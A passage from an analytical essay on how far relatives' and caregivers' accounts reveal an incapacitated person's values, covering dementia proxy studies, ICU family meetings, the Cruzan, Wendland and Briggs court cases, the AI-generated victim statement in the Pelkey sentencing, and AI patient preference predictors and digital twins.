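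Lee, Kim and Huo (2025), in *Spousal Discrepancy in Perceived Importance of Care Needs Among Couples*, studied 65 couples in which one partner had early Alzheimer's disease. Spouses underestimated how important physical needs were to their partners, but on average they agreed about psychological and social needs. The gap between the partners' views of physical needs was smaller when spouses felt more concern for their partners' feelings. Knowing more about dementia made no detectable difference to the gaps overall. In couples with a poor relationship, it was associated with a larger gap about psychological needs, perhaps because those spouses relied on what they had read about patients in general. This last finding needs replication because the study made many comparisons among only 65 couples.

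### Whether dementia distorts the person's own answers

These studies count the person's own answer as correct and any difference as the caregiver's mistake. Other dementia researchers attribute the same kind of difference to the person instead. *Dyadic influences on awareness of condition in people with dementia* explains that researchers commonly compare caregivers' ratings of a person's abilities with the person's own to measure how aware the person is of the condition. When caregivers report more problems, researchers infer that the person has not noticed them.

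In most of the 916 pairs in that study, the caregiver reported more difficulties than the person with dementia. The person's lack of awareness explained only part of this difference, because the result also depended on who was answering. Female caregivers reported more difficulties, and more stress, than male ones.

Caregivers also rate the person's quality of life lower than the person does. Keramat, Dao-Tran and Nguyen, in *Assessing the Agreement Between Self and Proxy Reported Responses*, compared ratings on a quality-of-life scale used in economic evaluations. The average was 0.667 when people with dementia answered for themselves and 0.523 when caregivers answered for them. The same pessimism could explain why caregivers underrate the person's values. A caregiver who sees that someone can no longer manage a trip into town may conclude that the person no longer cares about going.

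Values, however, are harder to check than abilities. If a man says he can still cook and his wife says he can't, someone can watch him try. There is no comparable test of whether cooking for himself matters to him, and his own answer should count for more than hers, even if he is wrong about whether he can cook.

His answer could still be misleading. Someone who depends on a relative may feel obliged to say that they don't want to be a burden, and may overstate how strongly they feel it. This could account for some of the large gap on that item. People with dementia might also tend to call everything very important, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because it would also have produced a gap for autonomy in the study of 228 pairs.

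If dementia distorted self-reports, we would expect larger gaps where it was more severe. The evidence is mixed. Miller found no connection with cognitive scores, and Reamy and colleagues found one only for the value of not being a burden. In the study of 228 pairs, each point lost on the 30-point cognitive test raised the odds of underestimation by about 15%. But a caregiver who gives up on a more impaired person would produce the same pattern, so we can't tell from these results whose answers are changing.

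Following families over time is a better way to find out. Reamy and colleagues did this with caregivers in *Values and Preferences of Individuals With Dementia*. According to *Care Values in Dementia*, caregivers came to think that the person cared less about these values, while people with dementia in other studies gave fairly stable answers. This suggests that the change was in the caregivers, though the evidence would be stronger if both sets of answers came from the same families. Stable answers also don't prove that the values are current, since someone may keep repeating what they have said about themselves for decades.

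When patients can no longer answer questions, researchers can sometimes test their preferences directly. *Identifying Preferences in Persons with Dementia* (2011) used such tests as the standard for checking what family members and professional caregivers reported. The tests are useful for things a person can be offered, such as a choice of activities, but it is much harder to see how they could measure a wish not to be a burden.

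Caregivers also have priorities of their own. In *Evaluation of Patient and Care Partner Values when Considering Dementia Treatment Outcomes*, 154 care partners and 47 people with dementia divided 100 points among six possible treatment benefits. Care partners gave more points to reducing agitation and combativeness than patients did. They were describing what they wanted themselves, so this does not show that they misjudged the patients. But if they assumed that patients shared their priorities, they would overestimate how much patients valued these benefits.

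If dementia really changes what someone values, a learner also has to decide which values to look for. Phillips and Wendler advise following the earlier ones. In support of this, the philosopher Karin Jongsma argues that people with dementia do not choose what they forget, so the resulting changes should not override an advance directive. *The problem of value change* replies that nobody chooses most of their values. They come from parents, education and chance meetings, and we respect them because the person affirms them as their own. A person with dementia may still be able to do that. On this view, a caregiver's accurate description of what someone cared about ten years ago may not match what that person values now.

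### What others can see in healthy people

Studies of people without dementia avoid these problems and suggest that informants know a fair amount about one another's values. In 2014, Henrik Dobewall and colleagues compared self-ratings with ratings by close acquaintances in Estonia. Although values are less visible than traits such as talkativeness, they found substantial agreement about both values and personality traits.

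Measuring how closely two people's ratings agree does not show whose ratings are more accurate. In a 2010 study, Simine Vazire asked participants, their friends and people who had just met them to rate the participants. Vazire then compared the ratings with the participants' scores on intelligence and creativity tests and their behaviour in situations that brought out anxiety or talkativeness. Participants were the best judges of their own anxiety. Friends judged participants' intelligence and creativity more accurately than the participants did, and all three groups judged talkativeness about equally well.

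Vazire explains the pattern by how visible a trait is to others and how much people want to have it. Outsiders cannot easily see anxiety, since much of it consists of thoughts and feelings. They can judge a person's intelligence more fairly than the person can, because most people badly want to think of themselves as intelligent.

By this reasoning, Ruth should know better than anyone how much she worries about being a burden, but her relatives might know better whether she is as generous as she likes to think. Values are hard for both the person and their relatives to judge, because they are partly hidden and people want to hold admirable ones. Vazire did not test values, so applying the theory to them is an extension, but it fits the dementia studies, where caregivers did worst on a concern that a person can easily keep to themselves.

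Informants tend to assume that others share their values more than their other traits. In 2009, Kibeom Lee, Michael Ashton and colleagues found that people overestimated how similar their friends were to them mainly in honesty and openness to new ideas, the two traits studied that are most closely tied to values. They did this much less with traits such as anxiety or orderliness. A daughter may therefore be less reliable about her mother's principles than about her mother's temper.

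Daniel Leising and colleagues reported in 2010 that informants described people more favourably the more they liked them. They called this the "letter of recommendation effect", because participants in personality research usually choose their own informants, much as job applicants choose their referees. The people who know someone best also tend to like them, so a learner who looks for the best-informed witnesses will mostly find ones who are biased in that person's favour.

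Friends do not obviously describe a person more flatteringly than the person does. In 2019, Hyunji Kim, Stefano Di Domenico and Brian Connelly pooled studies in which both people and informants had rated the people's personalities. The average ratings were very similar, though strangers were more critical. Friends' ratings may still be inaccurate, since they and the person may exaggerate by the same amount.

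Caregivers rate a person's values too low, even though they presumably love the person and might be expected to exaggerate an admirable wish such as sparing one's family. This may still be consistent with Leising's research, in which liking someone raised ratings, because strain in the relationship went with lower ratings in the dementia studies. Both results could come from a tendency to see more good in someone when the relationship is going well. Years of caregiving can wear down a relative's goodwill without ending their love.

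If this is right, the same informant may err in opposite directions at different times. Ruth's husband might have underrated her wish to spare him trouble in the months after her hip operation, when she refused help and shouted at neighbours. Three weeks after her stroke, he may overrate it. No study has followed informants through such a change, so the doctor cannot calculate a correction. But asking how he and Ruth were getting on before the stroke would give the doctor some idea of whether he is likely to underrate or overrate her wish.

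### Long marriages and confident guesses

Research on couples gives reason to doubt two things that will probably lead the doctor to give the husband's account extra weight: his almost fifty years with Ruth and his certainty. In 1997, William Swann and Michael Gill asked people in dating relationships to predict how their partners had answered questions about themselves and to say how confident they were. Confidence rose with the length of the relationship and with how involved people were in it, but accuracy did not rise as much.

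Swann and Gill argue that people become confident that they know their partner when they have built up a rich and coherent picture of them. Each shared experience adds detail, but the details can be wrong, and a coherent picture feels true even when they are. This may be how the husband came to call Ruth a fighter. The word connects her hip operation, her temper and her refusal of charity, and each new episode seems to confirm it.

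Benjamin Scheibehenne, Jutta Mata and Peter Todd found in 2011 that much longer relationships did not help either. They compared 38 young couples, together for about two years on average, with 20 older couples, together for about forty. Everyone rated dishes, films and kitchen designs on a four-point scale and predicted their partner's ratings. The young people got about 42% exactly right and the older people about 37%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

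The older couples differed from the young ones in age as well as in years together, so the study cannot show that a long marriage makes people worse at predicting each other's tastes. Older people may find it harder to predict anyone's tastes. The researchers suggest that couples who feel sure of each other may also stop paying attention and miss changes in what the other likes. If so, the husband's evidence about Ruth could be very good for her thirties and forties, when he got to know her, and weaker for recent years.

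Ruth's husband could also fail the test on kitchens and still understand her values, such as her need for independence. People may forget what their partner thinks of a film because it hardly affects them, but a wife's need for independence affects her husband every day. The doctor can get some idea of how well he understands her by asking him for occasions in the last few years when she did something he hadn't expected, and what he made of it.

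## How hospitals and courts use relatives' testimony

The spouses and caregivers in those studies answered a researcher's questions, and their answers had no consequences for anyone. When Ruth's family meets the doctor, their answers may decide whether she goes on a ventilator, so they may try to influence the decision as well as describe her. Even if they describe her accurately, the doctor may not use what they say.

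### What happens in family meetings

*End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* calls shared decision-making the ethical and professional standard in intensive care. Doctors should decide with the patient or surrogate and recommend treatment that fits the patient's values.

In 2019, Leslie Scheunemann and colleagues reported how often this happens, based on recordings of family meetings about 249 patients in 13 American intensive care units between 2009 and 2012. The patients had severe lung failure, could not make decisions, and had at least a 50% predicted chance of dying in hospital. In 244 of the meetings, doctors and relatives discussed the goals of care, such as whether to keep trying to prolong life.

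| What happened in the meeting | Meetings | Share of 244 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors and relatives exchanged information about the patient's values or preferences | 167 | 68% |
| They discussed how these applied to the decision | 108 | 44% |
| A relative said what the patient would choose | 33 | 14% |
| A doctor based a recommendation on the patient's values or preferences | 20 | 8% |

In 63 meetings, nobody discussed the patient's values or what they implied for treatment. It follows that in another 73, people discussed the values but not their implications for treatment. Ruth's doctor could likewise hear about her independence from her family and then go back to discussing her lungs, without discussing what that independence meant for her treatment.

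The study covered one meeting per patient, so some families may have discussed values on another day. Practice may also have changed since 2012. But *Family meetings in palliative care* reports a similar problem in an older study of 51 meetings in four American intensive care units. Doctors missed opportunities to support or inform the family in 29% of those meetings. Some of the missed opportunities were chances to explore what the patient would have wanted.

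Doctors who know a patient's values may still not act on them. *End-of-Life Care Decision-Making in Stroke* (Gao, Zhao and Hwang, 2021) describes an experiment in which doctors read about imaginary critically ill patients. Those who also read the family's account of the patient's values made similar recommendations to those who did not. *Shared Decision-Making Communication and Prognostic Misunderstanding in the ICU* reports a more hopeful result. It lists 13 recommended ways of communicating with families, and doctors who used more of them in a simulated case were more likely to provide care that matched the patient's goals. Those doctors may have been better in other ways too, so this does not prove that teaching the 13 behaviours would help.

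Medical notes can also obscure who reported a patient's values. In *The use of bioethical decision-making framework in the ICU*, researchers in Brazil took patients' preferences from the notes of family meetings, where relatives reported what the patients had told them. This is sensible when there is no better source. But if someone writes "values independence" in Ruth's notes, a doctor on the next shift may not realise that this is only her daughter's account.

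### How surrogates decide

For *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney asked 12 couples in England to make such decisions and explain them. Participants were aged 59 to 81 and had been with their partners for 41 years on average. They would accept a risky life-saving treatment for their partner at a chance of recovery about 9 percentage points lower than for themselves. The researchers also found a difference in this direction in their larger study.

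In the interviews, most participants said they had tried to choose what their partner would want. Many also thought about the grief of losing their partner, the wishes of their children, or the work of caring for a disabled spouse. One woman said of her partner's treatment, "I'm willing to risk that lower percentage, but I don't think he would." She could have described his preference well to a doctor and then made the opposite decision.

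Batteux and colleagues suspect that these couples understood each other's values better than their preferences. Most knew their partner would hate a severely diminished life but found it hard to judge how much risk of one the partner would take for a chance of recovery. Ruth's husband could be right that she dreads dependence and still not know whether she would accept a ventilator for a 30% chance of going home.

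Surrogates who have made real decisions give similarly mixed reasons. Batteux and colleagues review earlier interviews in which surrogates recalled conversations with the patient, but also weighed their own values, the importance of preserving life and the family's well-being. For *Developing an applied model for making decisions towards the end of life* (2021), Davies, De Souza and colleagues interviewed 21 family carers and 11 people with dementia in England. In two families, the reasons had nothing to do with what the person with dementia wanted. In one, run-ins with the neighbours started the discussion about a care home. In the other, a man refused an order not to resuscitate his wife because he felt it was like a life-support button.

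Some surrogates reject substituted judgment and decide by what they think is best for the patient. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, but it puts the number who did this at five in the summary, two in the account of the interviews and six in a table. The interviewees agreed much more about who should decide whether to use a preference predictor. According to the same table, 24 of them thought the surrogate should.

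### A report, a decision or a plea

Suppose Ruth's husband tells the doctor, "She's a fighter. You can't give up on her." He may be reporting that Ruth would want the ventilator, giving his own decision that she should have it, or begging the doctor not to let her die. The doctor needs to know which, because only the report is meant as evidence of what Ruth wanted.

A husband's plea for a ventilator is weak evidence that his wife wanted one, because he might make it whatever her wishes were. Suppose he would plead for it 90% of the time if she wanted it and 80% of the time if she did not. A doctor who was 50% confident that she wanted it should be only 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8), or 53%, confident after hearing the plea. A specific remark the husband remembers her making could be much stronger evidence.

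Relatives have strong reasons to plead for treatment. *Surrogate Perspectives* cites research in which a third of the family members who made decisions for intensive care patients developed symptoms of post-traumatic stress, as did nearly 82% of those who made end-of-life decisions. One of Batteux and colleagues' participants did not want "to be the one to say 'no'". A relative who feels this way may insist that the patient would want treatment, because refusing it feels like causing a death.

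Many surrogates also do not know what kind of answer the doctor wants. One of the 26 experienced surrogates said that people don't initially understand what they are being asked to do, and the researchers cite a study in which doctors often gave surrogates no guidance, or conflicting guidance. Ruth's doctor could explain that he wants to learn about her first and will discuss the decision afterwards. Gao and colleagues recommend open questions about what the patient valued and enjoyed before the illness. They also warn that relatives may remember a patient as more independent than she was, so the doctor should ask for recent examples.

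If the husband makes the decision himself, the notes should record that he chose the ventilator, and should not add that Ruth wanted it unless he gave the doctor reason to think so.

### What Nancy Cruzan told her housemate

When relatives disagree with a hospital or with each other, a judge may have to decide how much a remembered remark proves. Nancy Cruzan's case went to the US Supreme Court in 1990. A car crash in Missouri had left her in a persistent vegetative state at 25, and her parents wanted the hospital to remove her feeding tube.

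The trial judge relied mainly on Athena Comer, a friend who had shared a house with Cruzan. Comer described a serious conversation, about a year before the crash, that began with the sudden death of Comer's sister. Cruzan said she would not want to live unless she could live at least halfway normally. Cruzan's sister Christy recalled two other conversations, after a niece was stillborn and after their grandmother died, in which Cruzan spoke of death as better than a bare existence or repeated medical rescue.

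The trial judge allowed the parents to have the tube removed, but Missouri's highest court reversed the decision and called the remarks to the housemate unreliable. The US Supreme Court upheld that ruling five to four, holding that Missouri could require "clear and convincing" evidence of a patient's wishes before anyone withdrew life-sustaining treatment. Courts don't define this standard as a numerical probability, but it is stricter than "more likely than not", which most civil cases use, and less strict than the criminal standard of "beyond reasonable doubt".

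Chief Justice William Rehnquist defended the stricter standard by comparing the two possible mistakes. If the hospital wrongly kept Cruzan alive, someone could correct the mistake later, but nobody could undo a mistaken withdrawal. Suppose *p* is the probability that she would have refused the feeding tube, *S* is the harm of wrongly stopping and *C* is the harm of wrongly continuing. Stopping does less expected harm when

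*p* > *S* ÷ (*S* + *C*)

If wrongly stopping treatment and wrongly continuing it are equally bad, the threshold for stopping is a 50% probability that the patient would have refused treatment. If wrongly stopping is four times as bad, the threshold is 80%. Justice William Brennan, dissenting in the Cruzan case, disputed the comparison between the two mistakes. He argued that wrongly continuing treatment could also do irreversible harm, by prolonging an existence that Nancy Cruzan would have found degrading and changing how her family remembered her.

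Rehnquist also pointed out that a loving family's views may differ from the patient's. The research on projection supports him, but it casts more doubt on relatives' opinions than on a housemate's report of a remark. Brennan objected that Missouri's court had not even discussed the sister's evidence. This omission matters because several modest pieces of evidence can add up. If a judge needs to be 80% sure that a patient would refuse treatment and starts at 50%, a remark that triples the odds should raise the estimate to 75%. Two such remarks from separate conversations should raise it to 90%, but a judge who tests each one separately would reject both.

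After the ruling, Cruzan's former colleagues came forward with more memories of what she had said. Missouri had withdrawn from the case, so it did not contest their evidence. In December 1990 the trial judge found the evidence clear and convincing, and Cruzan died later that month after doctors removed her feeding tube. The colleagues had no obvious stake in the result. But they were recalling conversations from more than seven years earlier, and national news coverage of her condition could have affected their memories.

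### Robert Wendland's two conversations

California's highest court considered a harder case in 2001. Robert Wendland had suffered a severe brain injury when he crashed his truck in 1993. He later regained some consciousness and could follow simple instructions, though he could not speak or feed himself. His wife, Rose, decided against replacing a feeding tube that kept coming out, and his mother went to court to keep him alive.

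Rose testified that a few months before the crash, when her father was on a ventilator, Robert said he would never want to live like that. Shortly before the crash, his brother Michael warned him that his drinking could end in a terrible accident and leave him in the same position. According to the family, Robert told them not to let that happen to him. His daughter Katie remembered him saying that he would not want to live if he could not provide for his family, feed himself or talk.

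The court ruled against Rose. It required clear and convincing evidence because Wendland was conscious and had left no formal instructions. His remarks had not described his present condition precisely enough, and it was unclear whether he had meant them as instructions about his care. The trial judge also noted that Wendland made one remark while recovering from a night of drinking and the other when he was upset about his father-in-law. Wendland died of pneumonia a few weeks before the final decision.

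There were good reasons to be cautious. A man who pictures himself unconscious on a ventilator may not feel the same about being awake and disabled. Gao and colleagues describe a "disability paradox", in which people with serious disabilities often report a better quality of life than healthy people expect to have in the same condition. Wendland might have found more to value in his life than he had predicted. But few people describe in advance the exact injury they later suffer. A court that requires that much detail will continue treatment for nearly everyone who wrote nothing down, including many who would have refused it.

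Ruth's remark about her friend's nursing home has the same weakness, since she did not mention ventilators. Under the approach in Wendland's case, it would probably not be enough to take her off a ventilator. But that case concerned withdrawing treatment from someone whose relatives were in court, so it does not settle what her doctor should do in an ordinary family meeting.

### Paul Briggs's whole outlook

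English judges consider remembered remarks when deciding what is in a person's best interests. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires anyone deciding for a person who lacks capacity to apply this test, which includes considering the person's past and present wishes and feelings, and the beliefs and values that would have influenced their decision.

In 2016, Mr Justice Charles applied the Act to Paul Briggs, a police officer who had been in a minimally conscious state since a motorcycle collision. Briggs had not refused treatment in writing. His wife, Lindsey, asked the court to let doctors stop giving him food and water through a tube. She and other relatives reported conversations about severe injury and life support in which he had said he would not want to live that way. They also described what had mattered to him, including an active life with his family. The treating doctors and the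 Official Solicitor, who represented Briggs, thought treatment should continue.

Charles accepted the very strong presumption in favour of preserving life. But he held that if a court can establish with enough certainty what the person would have chosen, that choice should generally prevail. He was sure that Briggs would have refused further treatment if he had heard all the evidence himself. He ruled for the family, and Briggs died in a hospice in January 2017.

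The English judge said he was sure, so he did not simply accept weaker proof. He used the remarks as part of a larger picture of Briggs, whereas the American courts looked for remarks that closely matched the decision. The broader approach uses more of what relatives know, but it also gives them more chances to pass on shared mistakes, since a coherent picture of someone's character can be wrong in ways that a dated remark is not.

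Briggs's relatives also supported his wife, while Wendland's wife and mother opposed each other. Before giving weight to agreement among relatives, a judge should ask which of them heard a remark firsthand.

### When a witness stands to gain

Medical cases depend on relatives with emotional stakes, but many American states have barred some witnesses with a financial stake from testifying in disputes over a dead person's estate. These laws, called dead man's statutes, preserve part of an older rule. Until the nineteenth century, common-law courts generally barred anyone with a financial interest in a case from testifying. Legislatures later removed that general bar, but many states kept it for claims involving estates.

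Suppose Ruth dies and her brother claims that she borrowed $10,000 from him. Under a typical statute, he cannot testify about the conversation in which he says she agreed to repay it, because Ruth can no longer contradict him. A neighbour who overheard them and has nothing to gain can usually testify, and so can the brother if the estate waives its protection. The details differ from state to state.

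The rule stops some people from inventing promises, but it also blocks honest claims. Suppose 100 people say that a dead person owed them money, 80 of them are telling the truth, and none has any evidence besides their own testimony. The rule bars that testimony, so all 100 claims fail. More dishonest people might come forward without the rule, so these figures don't show whether it does more good than harm. But a determined liar can still get around it by forging a note or finding a false witness, while an honest brother who relied on a spoken promise has no remedy.

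John Henry Wigmore, an American authority on evidence, condemned these statutes for such reasons, and many later scholars have agreed with him. Courts already hear interested witnesses in other cases, where lawyers can question them about their motives and a jury can discount what they say. Some states therefore now require supporting evidence instead of barring the testimony. Others let the claimant testify but also admit the dead person's own letters and remarks, which courts might otherwise exclude as hearsay.

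Excluding an interested witness also excludes the most useful testimony that witness might give. If the brother admitted that Ruth had already repaid half the loan, the judge would have good reason to believe him, because the admission would cost him money. A similar rule in medical cases would leave judges with few informed witnesses, since not many patients have confided in someone like Athena Comer.

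### Words written for Christopher Pelkey

In those cases, the court knew it was hearing a witness's account of the absent person. In May 2025, an Arizona judge heard a relative's account in what seemed to be the dead man's own voice. A jury had convicted Gabriel Horcasitas of manslaughter for shooting Christopher Pelkey, a 37-year-old army veteran, during a road rage confrontation in 2021. At the sentencing, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI likeness of her brother addressed Horcasitas.

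WBHM's *After an Arizona man was shot* reports that Wales had kept a list for two years of what she would say at the hearing, but got stuck when she sat down to write her statement. She said she kept hearing in her head what her brother would say, so she wrote a script for an AI-generated video of him. Springfield News-Sun's *AI-generated video gave victim a voice at his killer's sentencing in Arizona* reports that the script reflected his forgiving nature. Unlike a chatbot of the dead, the video used only words she had written.

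The likeness told Horcasitas that they could have been friends in another life and that it believed in forgiveness. Wales also wanted the video to affect the judge, Todd Lang. PetaPixel's *Slain Man’s AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025) quotes her as saying, "Our goal was to make the judge cry."

Lang also had nearly 50 written statements and 10 spoken ones about Pelkey, according to Martinson's *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* (2025), but he singled out the video. "I loved that AI," he said, adding that the forgiveness felt genuine and fitted what he had heard of Pelkey's character. He sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years for manslaughter. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), this was the longest term available, and the prosecutors had asked for nine years.

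Horcasitas appealed the same day. Arizona argued that the video was reliable because Wales believed it reflected what her brother would have said, because they had been close, and because it agreed with a statement Pelkey had written, which another brother had read to the court. The first two reasons are weak, since close, confident relatives often make mistakes. Pelkey's own statement is much better evidence, but the judge could consider it without the video. According to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026), the family's side also argued that the video was clearly credited to Wales.

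On September 30, 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. Horcasitas's lawyers had not objected to the video at the hearing, so he had to show a fundamental error, and the three judges found one. They allowed the real footage of Pelkey that Wales had included, but held that the AI likeness was unreliable because it presented her imagined words as his. They wrote that "No disclaimer could cure that error." The video had opened by explaining that AI had recreated Pelkey, but the likeness also called itself a true representation of him.

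The judges acknowledged that they could not tell exactly how the video had affected the sentence. Oddly, Lang imposed the maximum term after watching a message of forgiveness. He may have punished Pelkey's killer more severely because Pelkey seemed likeable, or he might have imposed the same sentence without the video. The court did not need to know which, because Lang had clearly relied on the video and the court considered that enough to make the hearing unfair.

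Wales can still tell the court what she thinks her brother would have said. Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, reports that Wales is prepared to read the same script herself at the new hearing, which had no firm date in October. "Chris's sentiment does not change. The delivery method will," she said. This time the judge would hear her opinion in her own voice and could question how she reached it. But Gault reports that Lang will also decide the new sentence, and he has already watched the video in which Pelkey appears to forgive the man who killed him.

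## AI systems that predict or imitate an absent person

Stacey Wales wrote every word that her brother's likeness spoke in court. Other AI systems generate their own sentences or predictions about an absent person from information people have given them. How much a learner can trust the output depends mostly on where that information came from.

| What the system learns from | What that would be in Ruth's case | What could go wrong |
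|---|---|---|
| Population data | Other people's answers to a survey about ventilators | Ruth may differ from people like her |
| The person's own words | Her letters, emails and diaries | She may have written nothing relevant |
| The person's answers to test questions | Choices she made between imagined treatments before her stroke | Nobody may have asked her in time |
| Other people's descriptions | What her husband, daughter and brother say about her | The system inherits their errors |

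Preference predictors have so far relied mainly on surveys and the person's own answers, while chatbots that imitate the dead depend much more on what relatives choose to share.

### Predicting from people like Ruth

The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor because relatives often predict a patient's wishes wrongly and few patients have written a directive. Researchers would survey many competent people about which treatments they would want in various situations, and record each person's age, sex and similar characteristics. When a patient could no longer decide, the predictor would estimate what people with the same characteristics usually choose. If 75% of women like Ruth would refuse a ventilator, it would predict that she would refuse, and would be wrong about one in four such women.

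*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes the first machine-learning prototype. The researchers used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of health and ageing to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. They trained one model on demographic facts, one on information likely to be in hospital records, and one on richer information about the person's preferences. They repeatedly trained each model on four fifths of the participants and tested it on the rest. Average accuracy reached 70.6%.

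All three models predicted participants' answers better than the participants' own partners did. The comparison is useful because the models and partners predicted the same people's answers to the same question. But each model had learned from about 1,450 other people's answers, while the partners had to guess without knowing how common each answer was. Since the demographic model also did better than the partners, a system evidently doesn't need to know anything about a person as an individual to predict their answers better than their partner can.

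We learn much less from comparing the 70.6% with the 68% for relatives in the pooled studies, because the Swiss models predicted answers to one question, while those relatives predicted answers for many scenarios, some much harder than others. If 65% of the Swiss participants wanted resuscitation, the best model would be less than 6 percentage points more accurate than predicting "yes" for everyone.

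Critics object that even an accurate prediction of this kind fails to respect the patient, because it rests on what other people want. *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replies that predictors could be valuable even if this is right. Intensive care doctors often have to decide what is in a patient's best interests, and a predictor could help them do so faster and more consistently. The objection is also about respect, so a prediction can still be evidence of what the patient would want. If most women like Ruth would refuse a ventilator, her doctor has some reason to think that she would too, and her husband's testimony should then make the doctor more or less confident of this.

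### Predicting from a patient's own choices

If Ruth had answered some questions about treatment before her stroke, a model could be used to predict her answers to others. Cheng tested this approach with GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* The test used choice experiments, in which people repeatedly choose between imagined treatments that differ in features such as benefits and side effects. Given some of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted others with 70.5% accuracy in one experiment and 69.9% in another. In a third, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample choices to 64% with ten, then levelled off. Predictions were more accurate when the options differed more obviously.

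These results look similar to relatives' 68%, but Cheng's 50 patients were synthetic, generated from real people's responses, and may follow a simple pattern more faithfully than a person does. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues note in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* that the figure of about 70% came from data in which preferences were similar. It remains unclear, they write, whether language models can predict the choices of individuals who differ from one another, and those are the patients for whom a doctor most needs the predictor.

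The learning method matters as well as the data. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether language models could use 20 examples of how a person would allocate a donated kidney to predict that person's other decisions. The examples produced little or no systematic improvement. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 examples was right 82% of the time, or 76% when people could also answer that they were undecided. The examples therefore contained enough information, but the language models did not use it well.

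People can also train a predictor deliberately. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), 15 people in Singapore, aged 41 to 68, entered their preferences into an agent built on GPT-4o. They then decided whether they would want resuscitation in each of five situations, and agreed with the agent 86.7% of the time, or in 65 of 75 decisions. But a general rule like the one Shalowitz and colleagues tested might have done as well without any information about the individuals, because the situations ranged from a treatable infection to a patient with weeks to live.

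In Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves*, Kenny Choo, one of the researchers, also cautions that the scenarios were simplified and each participant had only one session. He argues that a loving, well-informed relative is often the wrong comparison for AI, because "for a growing number of people, it is AI versus nothing," or versus a stranger. Six of the 15 participants could not name anyone they would trust to decide for them.

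NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes plans to extend this prototype into a tool that learns how a person's priorities shift between situations and shows which values lie behind each recommendation. It would also point out inconsistencies for the person to consider. The tool could help someone in Ruth's position a year before a stroke, but it cannot help Ruth now because she can no longer train or correct it.

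### What "85% accurate" means

Supporters of personalised predictors often cite a study in which Joon Park and colleagues at Stanford and Google DeepMind interviewed 1,052 people about their lives for two hours each. Language models then used the transcripts to answer surveys as those people would. Earp and colleagues report that the models matched people's answers about 85% as consistently as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. They suggest that 85% accuracy about medical preferences would be much better than most human surrogates achieve.

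That compares figures on different scales. The 85% is a normalised accuracy:

normalised accuracy = accuracy of the predictions ÷ accuracy with which people repeat their own answers

*Twin-2K-500* (2025) shows how large the difference between raw and normalised accuracy can be. It used more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions to build "digital twins", models that answer as a particular person would. The twins' predictions were 71.7% accurate, or 87.7% when divided by the accuracy people achieved when they answered the same questions again. People therefore matched their own earlier answers about 82% of the time. If patients were equally consistent about treatment, relatives' 68% accuracy would become 83% (68 ÷ 82) on the normalised scale, and the apparent lead over them would shrink from 17 percentage points to about 2.

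A high score doesn't prove that a model has learned much about the individual. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that Park and colleagues' models scored 0.83 on a general social survey when given the interviews, and 0.74 when given only demographic facts. The interviews helped, but the models achieved most of that score without them. On games in which people made economic choices, the score was 0.66.

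In another study, personal information beyond demographics hardly helped. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports an accuracy of 0.748 for twins given a person's complete data and 0.746 for twins given only demographic facts, a difference well within chance. Random answers scored 0.629 on the same measure. A long conversation may reveal more about someone than hundreds of survey answers, but the two studies also used different questions, which could explain part of the contrast.

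A small average error can hide this problem, because a model can achieve it by giving everyone the usual answer. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested how well models could answer personality questionnaires as particular people would, including people with high or low scores. In many of the tests, the models stayed close to population averages or to their own default answers. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

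Other research is more favourable. The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind* reports that Aidan Wright and colleagues gave language models the video diaries or spoken thoughts of more than 160 people and had the models fill in personality questionnaires for them. The results closely resembled people's own ratings. The university also claims that AI often matched those ratings better than friends or family did, but later states that the study did not test this. The study does support the idea that people reveal a lot about themselves when they talk about ordinary things. This is a reason to preserve a person's own words, which relatives' descriptions may not replace.

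### Is a personalised predictor useful?

Earp and colleagues propose a personalised predictor to answer the objection about respect. Developers would fine-tune a language model (train it further) on a patient's emails, medical records, interviews and other material. Earp and colleagues would also allow data that describe the patient, so the predictor could draw on what Ruth's relatives say about her. As of their 2026 paper, they had not finished a detailed prototype.

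Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that such a predictor would fail no matter what the patient had left behind. If Ruth once wrote to a friend about ventilators, the doctor should read the letter itself, because fine-tuning would strip away its date, its recipient and any sign of whether she was joking. If she never wrote anything relevant, the model would fill the gap with patterns from other people's writing. It might, for example, have learned that people who order Chinese food and watch horror films tend to refuse life support. Its prediction would rest on the same kind of statistics as the population model's, but it would be written in Ruth's style, which could make her family trust it more.

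Marchegiani's alternative is a search tool that finds relevant statements in the patient's records and shows them word for word, with their dates and sources, grouped by whether they favor or oppose a treatment. Relatives and doctors would then weigh them. The dates would help Ruth's doctor, who could see that a remark about nursing homes was twelve years old. But relatives would still have to interpret the statements, and a husband who wants Ruth to live could read "I'll never give up" as a request for a ventilator.

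The argument is weaker when the evidence consists of many small clues. Suppose each of 20 remarks in Ruth's emails multiplies the odds that she would refuse the ventilator by only 1.1. No reader would think any of them worth mentioning. But if the remarks are independent, they multiply the odds by 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, which raises the probability of refusal from 50% to 87%. A good statistical model could find this combined effect, which a search for relevant statements would miss. If all 20 remarks came from one bad week, they would be little more evidence than a single remark, and the model would have to account for that.

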